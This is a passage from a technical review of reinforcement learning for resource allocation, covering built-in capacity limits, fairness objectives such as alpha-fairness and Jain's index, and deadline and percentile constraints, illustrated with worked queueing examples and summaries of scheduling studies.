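| Proposals | Proposals | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
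| Corrected actions | Proposals | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Corrected actions | Corrected actions | never reached | never reached |
| Corrected actions | Both | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

The arm never collided with anything when the system executed corrected actions. Pham and colleagues believe that learning from the corrected actions alone failed because these were at first too different from any action the policy was likely to choose. The most successful version made two updates, one with the proposed actions and a penalty for breaking the limits, and one with the corrected actions and the ordinary reward. The other versions with corrected actions lacked this penalty, so it may account for part of the gain.

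### Tests on allocation tasks

Bhatia and colleagues applied these ideas to simulations of two city services. In one, the agent distributed 32 ambulances among 25 stations every half hour and earned a point for each emergency that an ambulance reached in time. In the other, it distributed 760 shared bikes among 95 docking stations and lost a point for each customer who found no bike. Both simulations set a minimum and maximum number of ambulances or bikes for stations or regions. A minimum can protect a district with few emergencies, which would count for little in a reward based on total timely responses.

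They tested the modified softmax and two forms of projection. One projects the proposal outside the policy and penalises infeasible proposals. The other projects it inside the policy, using a fast approximation of OptLayer because the exact version was at least ten times slower. The approximation first subtracts any excess equally from all users. If this pushes someone below their minimum, it fixes them at the minimum and divides the rest again. It then does the same for the maximums. For example, if the capacity is 14 units, the proposal is 13 and 2, and the light user needs at least 1.8, the equal cut gives 12.5 and 1.5, and the correction gives 12.2 and 1.8.

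| Task | Baseline | Projection outside the policy | Modified softmax | Approximate projection layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambulances, regular demand | 342.9 | 342.1 | 339.4 | 341.2 |
| Ambulances, random surges | 309.3 | 316.5 | 312.3 | 353.2 |
| Bikes | −175 | −80.6 | −59.1 | −69.3 |

Under regular demand, the agents roughly matched the baseline, a fixed placement that ignored the minimums and maximums. The approximate projection layer was clearly best during surges, but the modified softmax did better on bikes, so neither method is best in general. Bhatia and colleagues kept a penalty on infeasible proposals even with the projection layer, because the layer's gradients alone did not lead to efficient learning.

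Winkel and colleagues compared PASPO with OptLayer and five methods that treat limits as long-run costs, including CPO, IPO and PPO with a learned multiplier. One of their three tasks was to divide computing jobs among nine servers of different speeds under five random linear limits, with a reward for each job finished within its maximum time. PASPO learned faster and reached a higher average return than the other methods in all three tasks. Only PASPO and OptLayer never broke a limit.

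The five cost-based methods were at a disadvantage because they had to learn the constraints from violations, while PASPO and OptLayer received them as explicit inequalities. The result is still useful to designers, who usually know a server's capacity and have no reason to make the agent learn it. The comparison with OptLayer is more informative for choosing between sequential allocation and projection, and it favours sequential allocation for problems of this size. Winkel and colleagues acknowledge that PASPO struggles when there are very many users.

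### Power limits by construction, latency by penalty

*Graph Neural Network Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resource Allocation* (Hu and Han, 2025) combines built-in limits with penalties. In its simulation, 25 drones use terahertz radio links, which are very fast but short-ranged, to relay data to one drone with a satellite connection. Each drone can transmit with at most 1 watt and has 64 groups of antennas. The agent, GLOVE, is trained to use as little power and as few antennas as possible.

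Two softmax steps enforce the power limit. One divides the available power into a used and an unused part, and the other divides the used part among five frequency bands. The same method divides the antennas, with shares for sending and receiving. The random variations the agent adds for exploration sum to zero for each resource, so they can't push the total over the limit.

Latency and packet loss depend on the drones' movements, the traffic and the queues along the route, so no output layer can guarantee them. Hu and Han put them in the reward:

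reward = −(10U + 5,000T + 0.1l)

where U is the average share of resources in use, T is the average latency and l is the number of lost packets. They decided against constrained training methods, which need many episodes and may still break limits afterwards. Instead, they chose large penalty weights and started training with most of the resources in use. If T is in seconds, going from full use of all resources to none would be worth only as much as 2 milliseconds of latency. The penalty applies to the whole latency, not just to the excess over a limit.

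GLOVE's resource use settled at about 20% of what was available, and it lost no packets during training. The average latency of packets arriving in any one time slot never exceeded 15 milliseconds, though individual packets may have taken longer. The competing agents had latencies of 46 milliseconds or more, and some lost over 400,000 packets. They had the same reward, and their actions also respected the power limits by construction, so neither feature explains GLOVE's advantage. Hu and Han attribute it to the network's design, which combines information about neighbouring drones with a separate path for each drone's own state.

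## How can fairness between users be written into the objective?

A capacity limit does not determine how users share the total. A designer can protect the users who would otherwise wait longest by replacing the sum of delays with a function that gives long delays extra weight. In the two-user example, cubing each user's average delay before adding considerably narrows the gap between their delays and raises the mean delay by only 6%. Objectives that compare users' long-run averages are harder to train on because they do not split into separate rewards for each step.

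### Measures of fairness

Suppose two jobs compete for one machine. The machine earns 4 points per second while it runs the first job and 1 point per second while it runs the second. Running only the first job gives the highest total, but the second job then never runs. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) uses a similar case to compare standard measures of fairness from Mo and Walrand's work on computer networks.

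Max-min fairness maximises the amount that the worst-off user receives. Proportional fairness compares percentage changes. An allocation x* is proportionally fair if every other possible allocation x satisfies

Σ (x_i − x_i*)/x_i* ≤ 0

so the percentage gains from any change never add up to more than the percentage losses. The same allocation maximises the sum of log x_i. α-fairness covers both measures with one formula. It maximises

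Σ x_i^(1−α)/(1−α)

with log x_i in place of the fraction when α = 1. Setting α to 0 gives the plain total, and as α grows, the solution approaches max-min fairness.

Jain's index, which Iradukunda and colleagues used in their wireless experiment, has this formula for n users:

J = (Σ x_i)² / (n · Σ x_i²)

The table applies these measures to the two jobs.

| Objective | Machine time for the first job | Points per second for each job | Total | Jain's index |
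| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total (α = 0) | 100% | 4, 0 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Proportional fairness (α = 1) | 50% | 2, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.74 |
| α = 2 | 33% | 1.33, 0.67 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Max-min fairness | 20% | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.00 |

Jain's index does not measure how much the users receive. If both jobs earned only 0.1 points per second, the index would still be 1, so it is more useful as a check on a policy than as the only objective.

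### From rates to delays

Network engineers designed these measures for data rates, where more is better. For delays, less is better, and the logarithm is unsuitable because it counts a rise from 10 to 20 seconds the same as a rise from 0.1 to 0.2. Minimising a sum of logarithms can therefore leave some users with very long waits. In the two-user example, minimising the sum of λ_i log W_i divides the capacity in proportion to traffic, and the light user waits nine times as long as the heavy user.

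A power above 1 has the right shape, because each further second of delay then adds more to the sum than the one before. Meister, Muller and Rudin (1971), in *New Optimization Criteria for Message-Switching Networks*, proposed this as an alternative to Kleinrock's criterion of lowest mean delay. They objected that a link with very little traffic could have a very long delay with almost no effect on the mean. Their criterion is equivalent to

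minimise Σ λ_i · W_i^k

In the two-user example, the best spare capacities are proportional to λ_i^(1/(k+1)). For k = 1, this is the square-root rule.

| Power k | Spare capacity (heavy, light) | Heavy user's delay | Light user's delay | Mean delay per request | Jain's index of the delays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3, 1 | 0.33 s | 1.00 s | 0.40 s | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2.54, 1.46 | 0.39 s | 0.68 s | 0.42 s | 0.93 |
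| ∞ | 2, 2 | 0.50 s | 0.50 s | 0.50 s | 1.00 |

Most of the light user's improvement comes from going from k = 1 to k = 3, which shortens its delay by 0.32 seconds and adds 0.02 seconds to the mean. Going on to equal delays shortens that delay by another 0.18 seconds and adds 0.08 seconds to the mean.

Meister and colleagues found a similar pattern in one of Kleinrock's own examples, a seven-link telegraph network. The busiest link carried about 77 times as much traffic as the quietest. The delays below follow from the link capacities they calculated for when traffic uses a quarter of the network's total capacity.

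| Power k | Delay on the quietest link | Delay on the busiest link | Increase in mean delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.44 s | 0.05 s | |
| 4 | 0.17 s | 0.07 s | 7% |
| ∞ | 0.09 s | 0.09 s | 23% |

They gave the last increase as 20% and argued that users of the busiest link would hardly notice it, because their delays remained short.

Raising each user's delay to a power k is another form of α-fairness. Since the delay is W_i = 1/s_i, minimising the sum of λ_i W_i^k is the same as making the spare capacities s_i α-fair, with α = k + 1 and each user weighted by its traffic λ_i. A total-latency reward has k = 1, so it already has α = 2.

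### What should be equal?

Equal delay is only one possible aim. Another is to split the capacity equally, which would give each user 7 units. The heavy user sends 9 requests per second, so its queue would grow by 2 requests every second, while the light user would wait only 0.17 seconds.

If job lengths differ, equal slowdown (delay divided by the work a job needs) may be more reasonable than equal delay. Suppose one user's jobs need 1 second of work and another's need 10. If every job has a delay of 12 seconds, the slowdowns are 12 and 1.2, so the user with short jobs has more reason to complain. If every job has a slowdown of 3, the delays are 3 and 30 seconds.

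The choice also affects the fairness score. Suppose nine users wait 1 second and a tenth waits 10 seconds. Jain's index is 0.33 if calculated from their delays but 0.92 if calculated from their speeds, defined as one divided by the delay. A designer who uses speeds could easily overlook the tenth user.

### The price of fairness

*The Price of Fairness*, by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, defines this price as the share of the highest possible total that is lost under a fair allocation. In the example with two jobs, the price is 37.5% for proportional fairness and 60% for max-min fairness.

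Bertsimas and colleagues start from a problem in air traffic control. When bad weather disrupts flights, the US Federal Aviation Administration has to decide which ones to delay. Researchers had developed schedules that minimised the total cost of delay, but most remained unused. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest this was because some airlines would have been worse off than under existing practice.

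The share of total utility lost by imposing fairness has proven upper bounds that depend only on the number of users. The bounds hold whenever the set of achievable outcomes is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two achievable outcomes is also achievable. Proportional fairness sacrifices much less total utility than max-min fairness, especially with many users.

In a chain of nine network links, each link can carry 1 unit of data per second. Nine users each need a different link, and a tenth needs all nine. The total is highest, at 9, when the tenth user gets nothing. Max-min fairness gives everyone 0.5, for a total of 5, which is 44% below the maximum. Proportional fairness gives the tenth user 0.1 and the others 0.9 each, for a total of 8.2, which is 9% below the maximum. It takes into account that each unit given to the tenth user takes a unit from each of the other nine.

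For delays, the equivalent loss is the increase in the mean. In the two-user model and its extension to more users, making delays equal raises the mean to 1/J times its lowest possible value, where J is Jain's index of the spare capacities under the square-root rule. In the two-user model, this factor is 1/0.80 = 1.25. It depends on how unequal the traffic is but not on how busy the system is. If one user sent nearly all the traffic and 99 others sent almost nothing, equal delays would make the mean almost 100 times as long. In such a system, a moderate power is a better choice than strict equality.

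### Why fairness of averages is not a sum of rewards

Suppose a server can serve only one of two users in each step. Jain's index, computed for each step, is then always at its minimum of 1/2, even if the users take turns and their long-run averages are equal. A reward equal to this per-step index would be the same whether the users take turns or the server always serves the same one.

Si Salem, Iosifidis and Neglia (2022), in *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation*, distinguish slot-fairness, which applies within each step, from horizon-fairness, which applies over the whole run. They argue that horizon-fairness reduces total utility less. Suppose a server can split each step between two users. In odd steps, a full step would give user A 2 units or user B 1 unit, and in even steps the reverse. Max-min fairness within each step gives both users 0.67 units per step. If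 the server always serves the user with the better connection, both average 1 unit per step, and the total is the highest possible.

Horizon-fairness conflicts with the value functions that most reinforcement learning algorithms use, because these count only future rewards. In an ordinary sum, past rewards add the same amount to every option, so an agent can ignore them when it chooses an action. With a fairness objective, the best action depends on them. Suppose user A has received 6 units and user B has received 2, the server has two units left to give, and the objective is the sum of the logarithms of the totals, which is largest when their product is largest. Giving both units to B is best, because the product is then 6 × 4 = 24, compared with 7 × 3 = 21 for one unit each and 8 × 2 = 16 for both to A. If B had received 6 and A 2, it would be best to give both units to A, even if the queues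 and channels were the same.

One remedy is to include history in the state. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) describes fairness over time as non-Markovian, meaning it depends on history as well as the current state, and studies how memory helps an agent act fairly. It adds that fairness may matter at points during a process as well as at its end. But the number of possible memory states can become very large. If a server gives one unit per step to one of eight users, there are about 2 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of totals after 1,000 steps.

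*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes a memory in which older allocations gradually count for less. For example, if the agent multiplies each user's total by 0.99 before adding the latest allocation, the total never exceeds 100 times the largest single allocation, so the range of values in the memory no longer grows with the length of the run. However, a user's neglect long ago also gradually counts for less.

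An agent can also be fair without memory by choosing at random. Agarwal and Aggarwal (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards*, point out that in a system with one state, a deterministic policy without memory always serves the same user. With two users, choosing each with probability 1/2 equalises their averages over an infinite run, but over a short run it is less reliable than taking turns. After 100 steps, the standard deviation of each user's number of turns is 5, so a split of 55 to 45 would be ordinary.

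Even with memory, an agent may be unable to guarantee horizon-fairness if conditions change unpredictably. Si Salem and colleagues study an agent that learns each step's conditions only after acting, and compare its fairness with that of the best fixed allocation in hindsight. They prove that no method can guarantee that this gap will shrink to zero if conditions can change almost arbitrarily. Their own method guarantees it when the changes are restricted, though the restrictions still allow, for example, periodic changes in demand.

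A designer can avoid these difficulties by applying the powers of delay to each request separately. The reward can subtract the cube of each request's latency, or equivalently 3a² per second for every unfinished request of age a. These penalties add up over time, so ordinary algorithms can handle them. In the M/M/1 model, the average cube of a user's latencies is six times the cube of the average latency, so the best split is the same as for k = 3 in the table. The best split may differ in other systems, because this reward also penalises variation among a single user's requests. The state must include the ages of waiting requests, which provide the record of who has waited.

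### Training on the fairness of average returns

Agarwal and Aggarwal's method adapts REINFORCE, the policy-gradient algorithm described earlier. The agent runs a batch of episodes, estimates each user's average return J_i and applies the chain rule to the fairness function f:

∇f = Σ (∂f/∂J_i) · ∇J_i

For α-fairness, user i's weight ∂f/∂J_i is J_i^(−α). With α = 2, a user with half another's return gets four times the weight. So the agent trains on a weighted sum of the users' rewards and updates the weights as their returns change.

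Agarwal and Aggarwal tested this on a simulated base station that served one user per step. With eight users and α = 2, their agent did better than choosing users at random. A DQN and an ordinary policy-gradient agent did not, although both received the fairness achieved so far as their reward. For proportional fairness, they also compared their methods with a rule that mobile networks already use, which serves the user with the highest ratio of current data rate to data received so far. With four and six users, the learned policies came close to this rule but did not beat it.

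A second test involved eight queues at one server. Each served request earned a quality score that fell as its latency rose. If user i sends λ_i requests per step and all of them are served with average quality q_i, the user's return per step is λ_i q_i. Whether traffic affects a user's weight in the objective then depends on α. With α = 1, log(λ_i q_i) = log λ_i + log q_i, so the traffic term is a constant and every user's quality counts equally. With α = 2, light users count for more. At equal quality, the same small improvement would count 30 times as much for a user who sends 0.01 requests per step as for one who sends 0.3.

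In the α = 2 test, the queues received a total of 1.27 requests per step, but the server could handle only one. Serving the longest queue was fairer at first, but the trained agent was fairer by the end of each run. In the other test, which used half load and a weighted version of proportional fairness, the trained agent beat a DQN throughout.

*Multi-objective Scheduling in Wireless Networks with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Toure, Tsilimantos and colleagues, reports more success with a reward based on cumulative fairness. The reward combines throughput, Jain's index of the data delivered so far and a penalty for dropped packets. The system's operator can change the balance between throughput and fairness without retraining the agent. With the balance set entirely to fairness, the index for eight devices reached 0.984, and the agent beat two proportional-fairness rules on throughput,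 fairness and dropped packets. One likely reason is that the state included each device's average throughput so far, so the agent could detect which devices had fallen behind.

### Guarantees and instability

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combine similar weights with trust-region updates. They study several agents that act separately and each receive a reward. If A_i is agent i's advantage and V_i its expected return, each update uses the fair advantage

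A_F = Σ A_i/(ν + V_i)^α

where ν is a small positive number that keeps the denominator above zero. If one agent's return is ten times another's and ν is negligible, its weight is a tenth as large for α = 1 and about a thirtieth as large for α = 1.5.

Xu and colleagues prove that no update lowers the fairness objective and that training approaches policies that no single agent can improve by changing its own behaviour. The proof subtracts a penalty of C times the change in the policy. For two agents, a discount factor of 0.99 and values of 1 for α, ν and the largest advantage, C is about 159,000, so each update could change the policy only very slightly. The practical algorithms instead limit the change to a fixed amount, so the strict guarantee no longer applies.

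They tested the algorithms on two games in which agents gather apples from a shared supply. In one game, the fair versions gathered slightly more apples than versions trained to maximize the total, and shared them more equally. In the other, they gathered barely more, and an earlier fairness method without such guarantees seemed to do better. Training became unstable when α was above 1, because the weights then depended heavily on the agents that were learning worst.

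The two-user example has a similar instability. With k = 3, the weight on user i's delay is 3λ_i W_i². At the split with the lowest total latency, both weights are 3, so an agent that fully optimised for them would move to equal delays. The weights would then become 6.75 and 0.75, and optimising for those would return the agent to the original split. It would alternate between these two splits and never reach the best one, which lies between them. With k = 5, the swings would grow. Small policy updates between changes in the weights prevent this, and Xu and colleagues likewise found that tighter limits on each update helped.

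Both methods require positive returns when they use α-fairness, but a latency reward is negative. A designer can instead use a quality score that falls as latency rises, as Agarwal and Aggarwal did, or minimise powers of the average delays.

### Exact solutions and identical users

In small problems, an algorithm can avoid the unstable weights. Ju and colleagues describe a policy by how often it leads to each pair of state and action. Each user's expected return is a linear function of these frequencies, so an α-fair objective is a concave function of them. A standard convex solver can then find the best policy if the system's behaviour is known. Otherwise, their algorithm estimates that behaviour from experience and plans with optimistic values within the margin of error. They prove that the total shortfall in fairness over K episodes grows no faster than √K, apart from logarithmic factors.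 They also provide a policy-gradient version for larger problems.

A fairness objective that compares users' expected returns can hide unfairness within a run. Suppose a server tosses a coin at the start of each run to choose between two users, then serves only the winner. The users have equal expected returns, but in each run one of them gets nothing. That may be acceptable if the same users take part in many short runs, but not if there is one long run.

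Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, study users whose situations evolve separately but who draw on the same limited resources. They prove that if the users are identical, no separate fairness objective is needed. From any policy, one can construct another that treats the users alike and gives each of them the average expected return, so the highest total is achievable with equal expected returns. The result holds for α-fairness and for the generalised Gini function, which sorts users from worst to best off and gives the worst-off the largest weight.

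The policy must treat users alike, but ordinary training does not ensure this. In the wireless experiment by Iradukunda and colleagues, a DQN accidentally favoured some of three identical users over others. Tu and colleagues prevent this by giving their neural network only the number of users in each state, not their identities.

The test used ageing machines that compete for a limited number of replacements. The table gives the generalised Gini scores for five machines under two cost structures (higher is better).

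| Method | Exponential costs | Quadratic costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact optimum | 13.77 | 15.91 |
| Agent that sees only counts | 12.96 | 15.87 |
| Ordinary agent trained on the total | 12.83 | 14.73 |
| Replacing each machine in turn | 11.87 | 14.64 |
| Random choice | 8.95 | 11.98 |

Replacing machines in turn gives each machine an equal share of the replacements, but this policy scored below both agents because it ignores the machines' condition. The theorem would not cover the two-user example, because the heavy and light users have different traffic.

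### A wireless scheduler rewarded for the spread of delays

López-Sánchez, Villena-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *Latency Fairness Optimization on Wireless Networks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent directly for the distribution of delays among users. In their simulation, a 5G base station serves 60 users. Every millisecond, it assigns each block of spectrum to the user with the highest score

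g · W^β · r

where r is the data rate the user could get on that block, W is the total waiting time of the packets in the user's queue, and g is larger for users with low recent data rates. The agent only adjusts the exponent β, by at most 0.1 per step. With β = 0, the formula is a proportional-fairness rule that ignores waiting time. With β = 1, it is an established rule called M-LWDF, and with a very large β it always picks the longest wait.

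No standard defined fair delays, so López-Sánchez and colleagues set their own target. Roughly, the users' delays should be spread evenly between 50% and 150% of the average. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the delays meet this target. If the spread is too wide, it gets a small reward for raising β and a penalty of 1 otherwise. If the delays are too similar, it gets a small reward for lowering β, because strict equality tends to lengthen the average delay. Rewarding the agent at each step can work because users who were neglected earlier already have longer waiting times.

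| Scheduler | Average delay | Average delay of the worst-off user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M-LWDF | 37 ms | 134 ms |
| Trained agent | 54 ms | 95 ms |
| Longest wait first | 163 ms | 4,193 ms |
| Proportional fairness in data rates | 1,228 ms | 3,965 ms |

Compared with M-LWDF, the agent cut the worst-off user's delay by 29% but raised the average delay by 44%. The agent met the target 90% of the time. The rule that always serves the user who has waited longest did badly because it ignores channel quality and so wastes spectrum on users with poor connections. The last row shows that fairness in data rates can do little to reduce delays.

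The target excludes the 10% of users with the longest delays, here six people, on the grounds that their channels are unusually poor. These may be the users who most need protection. When López-Sánchez and colleagues excluded 20%, the average delay fell to 40 milliseconds, but delays among the remaining users were too unequal 13% of the time, up from 7%.

### Congestion control

On the internet, each sender chooses its own rate through congestion control, without a central scheduler to divide a link's capacity. Aurora, a deep reinforcement learning system from 2019, sets this rate based on the throughput, latency and packet losses that the sender observes. Its developers left open whether it could learn to share a link with other protocols. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that such an agent could become a "bandwidth hog" that keeps raising its rate and leaves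 too little for others. The paper adds rules to Aurora's training to discourage this behaviour.

Selfish rewards can lead to this outcome even in a small model. Two senders share a link with a capacity of 10, and each sender's reward is its own rate minus the delay, or x_i − 1/(10 − x_1 − x_2). A sender alone on the link does best at a rate of 9. If a second sender then arrives, it sends nothing, because any data it sent would increase the delay by more than it increased its rate. The first sender therefore has no reason to slow down. Any other split with a total of 9 is equally stable, since the reward determines only the total.

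If each sender's reward is instead log x_i minus the delay, the only stable outcome is for each to send at a rate of 4. The logarithm makes a sender's first units of data the most valuable, so a new sender raises its rate until it has its share. The total rate falls from 9 to 8, and the delay halves.

Later designs include fairness in training. *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control* (2024) presents Astraea, which trains several senders together with fairness, quick responses and stable rates as explicit goals. The paper reports much better fairness and stability when several senders share a link, and otherwise comparable performance to other methods.

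*Fair-Aurora* (2026) tests three changes to Aurora, which had trained with only one sender on the link. Adding a modest fairness term to the reward gave the best Jain's index, 0.876. Giving the agent extra information, with the reward unchanged, gave 0.863, and making the agent more sensitive to packet loss had a similar effect. Total throughput stayed within 1% of the original Aurora's in all three cases. With two senders, an index of 0.876 would still mean that one gets 2.2 times as much as the other. Beyond a point, increasing the fairness term or the sensitivity to loss made the results worse, which *Fair-Aurora* attributes partly to the senders starting at different times in the tests.

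## How can an agent be held to deadlines rather than to an average?

A designer can hold an agent to deadlines by replacing the average latency in the reward with a limit on the share of requests that finish late. The limit has to apply to each user separately, because a share pooled over all users can hide a neglected user just as an average can. Such limits slow learning, because few requests are late in a good system and the agent therefore has few violations to learn from.

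### Late requests in the two-user example

Suppose requests should finish within 1 second, and the light user's average delay is at the 0.6-second limit from earlier sections. This user then has 1/0.6 = 1.67 units of spare capacity and, by the earlier M/M/1 formula, e^(−1.67) = 19% of its requests are late. The table compares this split with three others.

| Split | Spare capacity (heavy, light) | Heavy user's late share | Light user's late share | Late share of all requests |
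| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest late requests | 3.10, 0.90 | 4.5% | 41% | 8.1% |
| Lowest total latency | 3, 1 | 5.0% | 37% | 8.2% |
| Light user's average at 0.6 s | 2.33, 1.67 | 9.7% | 19% | 10.6% |
| Equal delays | 2, 2 | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% |

Simply counting late requests leaves the light user worse off. Adding spare capacity for user i prevents late requests at a rate of λ_i e^(−s_i). This rate is proportional to the user's traffic, so the heavy user again gets most of the capacity.

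No split keeps both users' share of late requests at 5%. Each user would need ln 20 ≈ 3 units of spare capacity, or 6 in all, but only 4 are available. A learned multiplier for this limit would grow without bound. To meet the limit, the system would have to refuse about two of the ten requests that arrive each second or move them to another server. If a refusal counts as a failure, refusing two at random raises the failure rate to 24%, which is worse than the equal split.

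### Limits on the slowest requests

A chance constraint limits the probability that a request is late:

P(T > d) ≤ ε

where T is the request's delay, d is the deadline and ε is the share that may miss it. A percentile constraint expresses the same limit in seconds. Requiring a 95th percentile of at most 1 second is equivalent to setting d to 1 second and ε to 5%. In finance, this percentile is the value at risk. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst cases, such as the slowest 5% of requests.

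For the light user with an average delay of 0.6 seconds, the 95th percentile is 1.8 seconds and the CVaR, the mean delay of the slowest 5% of requests, is 2.4 seconds. A chance constraint, like goodput, gives the agent no reason to finish a request that has already missed its deadline, whereas CVaR keeps rising while the request waits.

All three are easy to estimate from samples. With 1,000 recorded delays, the designer counts those above 1 second for the chance constraint, takes roughly the 50th largest for the percentile, and averages the 50 largest for CVaR. But few samples come from the worst cases. If requests were independent, estimating a late share of 5% with a standard error of a tenth of its value would take 1,900 requests. The same precision for a late share of 0.1% would take about 100,000, or more than a day at one request per second. At that share, a batch of 100 requests would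 contain no late ones about 90% of the time, so the agent would have no violation to learn from in most updates.

### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

Some limits apply to a total, such as at most three late requests per minute. The right action then depends on how many requests have already been late in that minute. After one, the agent can risk another to save capacity, but after three it can't. If the state does not include this count, the agent has to treat both situations alike.

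*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state. The agent receives the ordinary reward while the total stays within the allowance. The step that takes the total over the allowance incurs a penalty of λ times the whole total, and each later unit of cost incurs a further λ. A run with total cost D therefore loses λD if D exceeds the allowance, and nothing otherwise. Yu and colleagues' counter, described earlier, serves a similar purpose for long-run averages.

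The form of the penalty determines the type of limit. If every run over the allowance loses the same amount, the limit applies to the probability of exceeding the allowance, which is a chance constraint. If each run loses λ times its excess, the limit applies to the expected excess. Jiang and colleagues call this a CVaR constraint, although CVaR usually means the average of the worst cases. With an infinite λ, the agent avoids every run that could exceed the allowance.

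A finite λ can also satisfy a chance constraint. Let Ψ* be the best return without any limit, and Ψ the best return of a policy that never exceeds the allowance c. The agent could choose the second policy, so the expected penalty under its actual policy is at most Ψ* − Ψ. A run that exceeds the allowance incurs a penalty of more than λc, so the probability of such a run is at most (Ψ* − Ψ)/(λc). For example, if limiting every minute to three late requests lowers the best return by 30 points, then with λ = 200, at most 30/(200 × 3) = 5% of minutes exceed the allowance.

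The argument holds only if some policy never exceeds the allowance. In a queue with random arrivals, such a policy may not exist, because a burst can make any number of requests late unless the system can refuse some.

Jiang and colleagues tested this method on simulated grids and driving, not scheduling. On one grid, an agent had to reach a goal while keeping the expected cost of crossing pits to at most 2. Both versions of the method met this limit after about 1,000 episodes, while two earlier constrained methods did not. The researchers acknowledge that λ may need tuning for each environment, and they did not test chance constraints.

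### Rewarding only punctual deliveries

To meet the deadline of a single request, an agent needs the time remaining in its state. The wireless scheduler in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resource Constrained Multiclass Scheduling in Wireless Networks*, by Avranas, Ciblat and Kountouris, includes it. Whenever a user's data arrives on time, the agent earns a reward equal to that user's importance weight. It satisfied as many users as a method that optimised each time slot separately, while using 13% less power and bandwidth. But if all users have equal weights, the reward still gives the agent an incentive to neglect those with weak connections, because they need more bandwidth for the same request.

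Zhang, Liu and Wang (2025), in *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Framework for Hard Latency Constrained Resource Scheduling*, apply the same principle to large packets that arrive in bursts. Their simulated base station serves eight or ten users, and sending a packet can take several one-millisecond slots. In one configuration, deadlines range from 4 to 7 slots. The station drops any packet not fully sent by its deadline, and the reward is the amount of data in the packets completed in time.

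If all packets have the same size and deadline, maximising this reward minimises the share that miss the deadline. But in the configuration just mentioned, average packet sizes range from 22 to 82 kilobits, so delivering one large packet on time can add almost as much reward as delivering four small ones.

The reward is also sparse, because the agent receives nothing for a packet until its last part arrives. To speed up learning, the policy combines a new neural network with networks trained in similar environments and a hand-written rule that favours long queues. Training adjusts how often the agent uses each. The agent chooses only a priority weight for each user, and a standard algorithm turns the weights into transmissions.

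This design learned faster and delivered more data on time than PPO, three other learning methods and the hand-written rule alone. Part of the lead comes from most of the competing agents having started from scratch. Zhang and colleagues also tried maximising throughput under an explicit constraint that at most 1% of packets be late. After 130 rounds of training, this version had not converged and still lost too many packets, while the version without the constraint lost fewer. Rewarding only data that arrives on time may therefore be more practical when violations are rare, but it doesn't guarantee how much of the data will be on time.

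### A target for the share of punctual packets

*Percentile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning and Reward Based Personalization* (Tehrani and Alsoliman, 2025) sets an explicit limit on the share of packets that may arrive late. In its simulation, companies without their own radio network rent blocks of spectrum from an operator. Every second, a company's agent decides how many blocks to request, and a scheduler shares them among two to six users. In the main comparison, the agent should use as few blocks as possible while keeping the share of packets that take longer than 5 milliseconds to at most 10%.

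A Lagrangian reward subtracts the number of blocks and adds a multiplier times the share of packets that arrive on time. It fails if the agent starts with far too few blocks. Every packet is then late, and a few more blocks shorten the delays but not enough for any packet to arrive on time. Only the number of blocks affects the reward, so the agent requests fewer until it requests none. Tehrani and Alsoliman call this an "unlearnable region". Their modified reward encourages the agent to request more blocks while it is far below the target. In their example, both the original and modified rewards peak at 55 blocks.

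A graded penalty can also make the reward fall gradually near the deadline. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), an agent that adjusts the capacity of cloud services receives the full reward when latency is within the target, a linearly decreasing reward between the target and a higher threshold, and a sharp penalty above that threshold.

The table shows results for the spectrum agents under changing traffic.

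| Method | Average blocks used | Packets within 5 ms | Mean delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent with percentile target | 56.2 | 89% | 3.0 ms |
| Agent with mean-delay target | 54.8 | 75% | 4.9 ms |
| Rule that adds blocks when too many packets are late | 54.7 | 78% | 4.5 ms |
| Fixed number for average traffic | 60 | 72% | 6.0 ms |
| Fixed number for peak traffic | 120 | 100% | 1.1 ms |

The percentile agent used 2.5% more blocks than the agent trained on mean delay, came within one percentage point of its target, and cut the mean delay by 38%. The comparison somewhat favors the percentile agent, because the other agent's target was a mean delay of 5 milliseconds, the same as the deadline. A lower mean target would have let more packets meet the deadline, though probably with more blocks.

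The formal constraint applies to each user, but the reward pools all of a company's packets. If one user accounts for a tenth of those packets, all of that user's packets could be late without the company exceeding the 10% limit.

### A separate target for each flow

*A Constrained RL Approach for Cost-Efficient Delivery of Latency-Sensitive Applications* (Aygün, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) avoids pooling by setting a target for each flow, a stream of packets from one source to one destination. The agents minimise transmission cost while delivering a minimum share of each flow before its packets expire. Classical network control, which limits average delay by keeping queues bounded, doesn't help meet these targets. The network drops expired packets, so its queues stay bounded even if nothing arrives in time.

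One agent chooses routes, and an agent at each node decides how many packets to send, hold or drop. Each flow has its own learned multiplier, which starts high so that the agents first learn to deliver on time and then to save resources. The training program saves a policy only if it meets every target, the multipliers are stable and the reward is the best so far. This reduces the risk of keeping a policy that breaks a limit.

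In the test, two devices each sent a flow of data to a central server through a small simulated network. The agents had to deliver 70% of the first flow within 6 time slots and 60% of the second within 4. Aygün and colleagues compared the agents with backpressure, a standard rule that sends packets towards shorter queues, and universal max-weight, which fixes each packet's route at the source. All three methods met the targets in light traffic. When each flow reached 10 packets per slot, backpressure missed the first flow's target, while the agents met both targets at a much lower cost than either rule.

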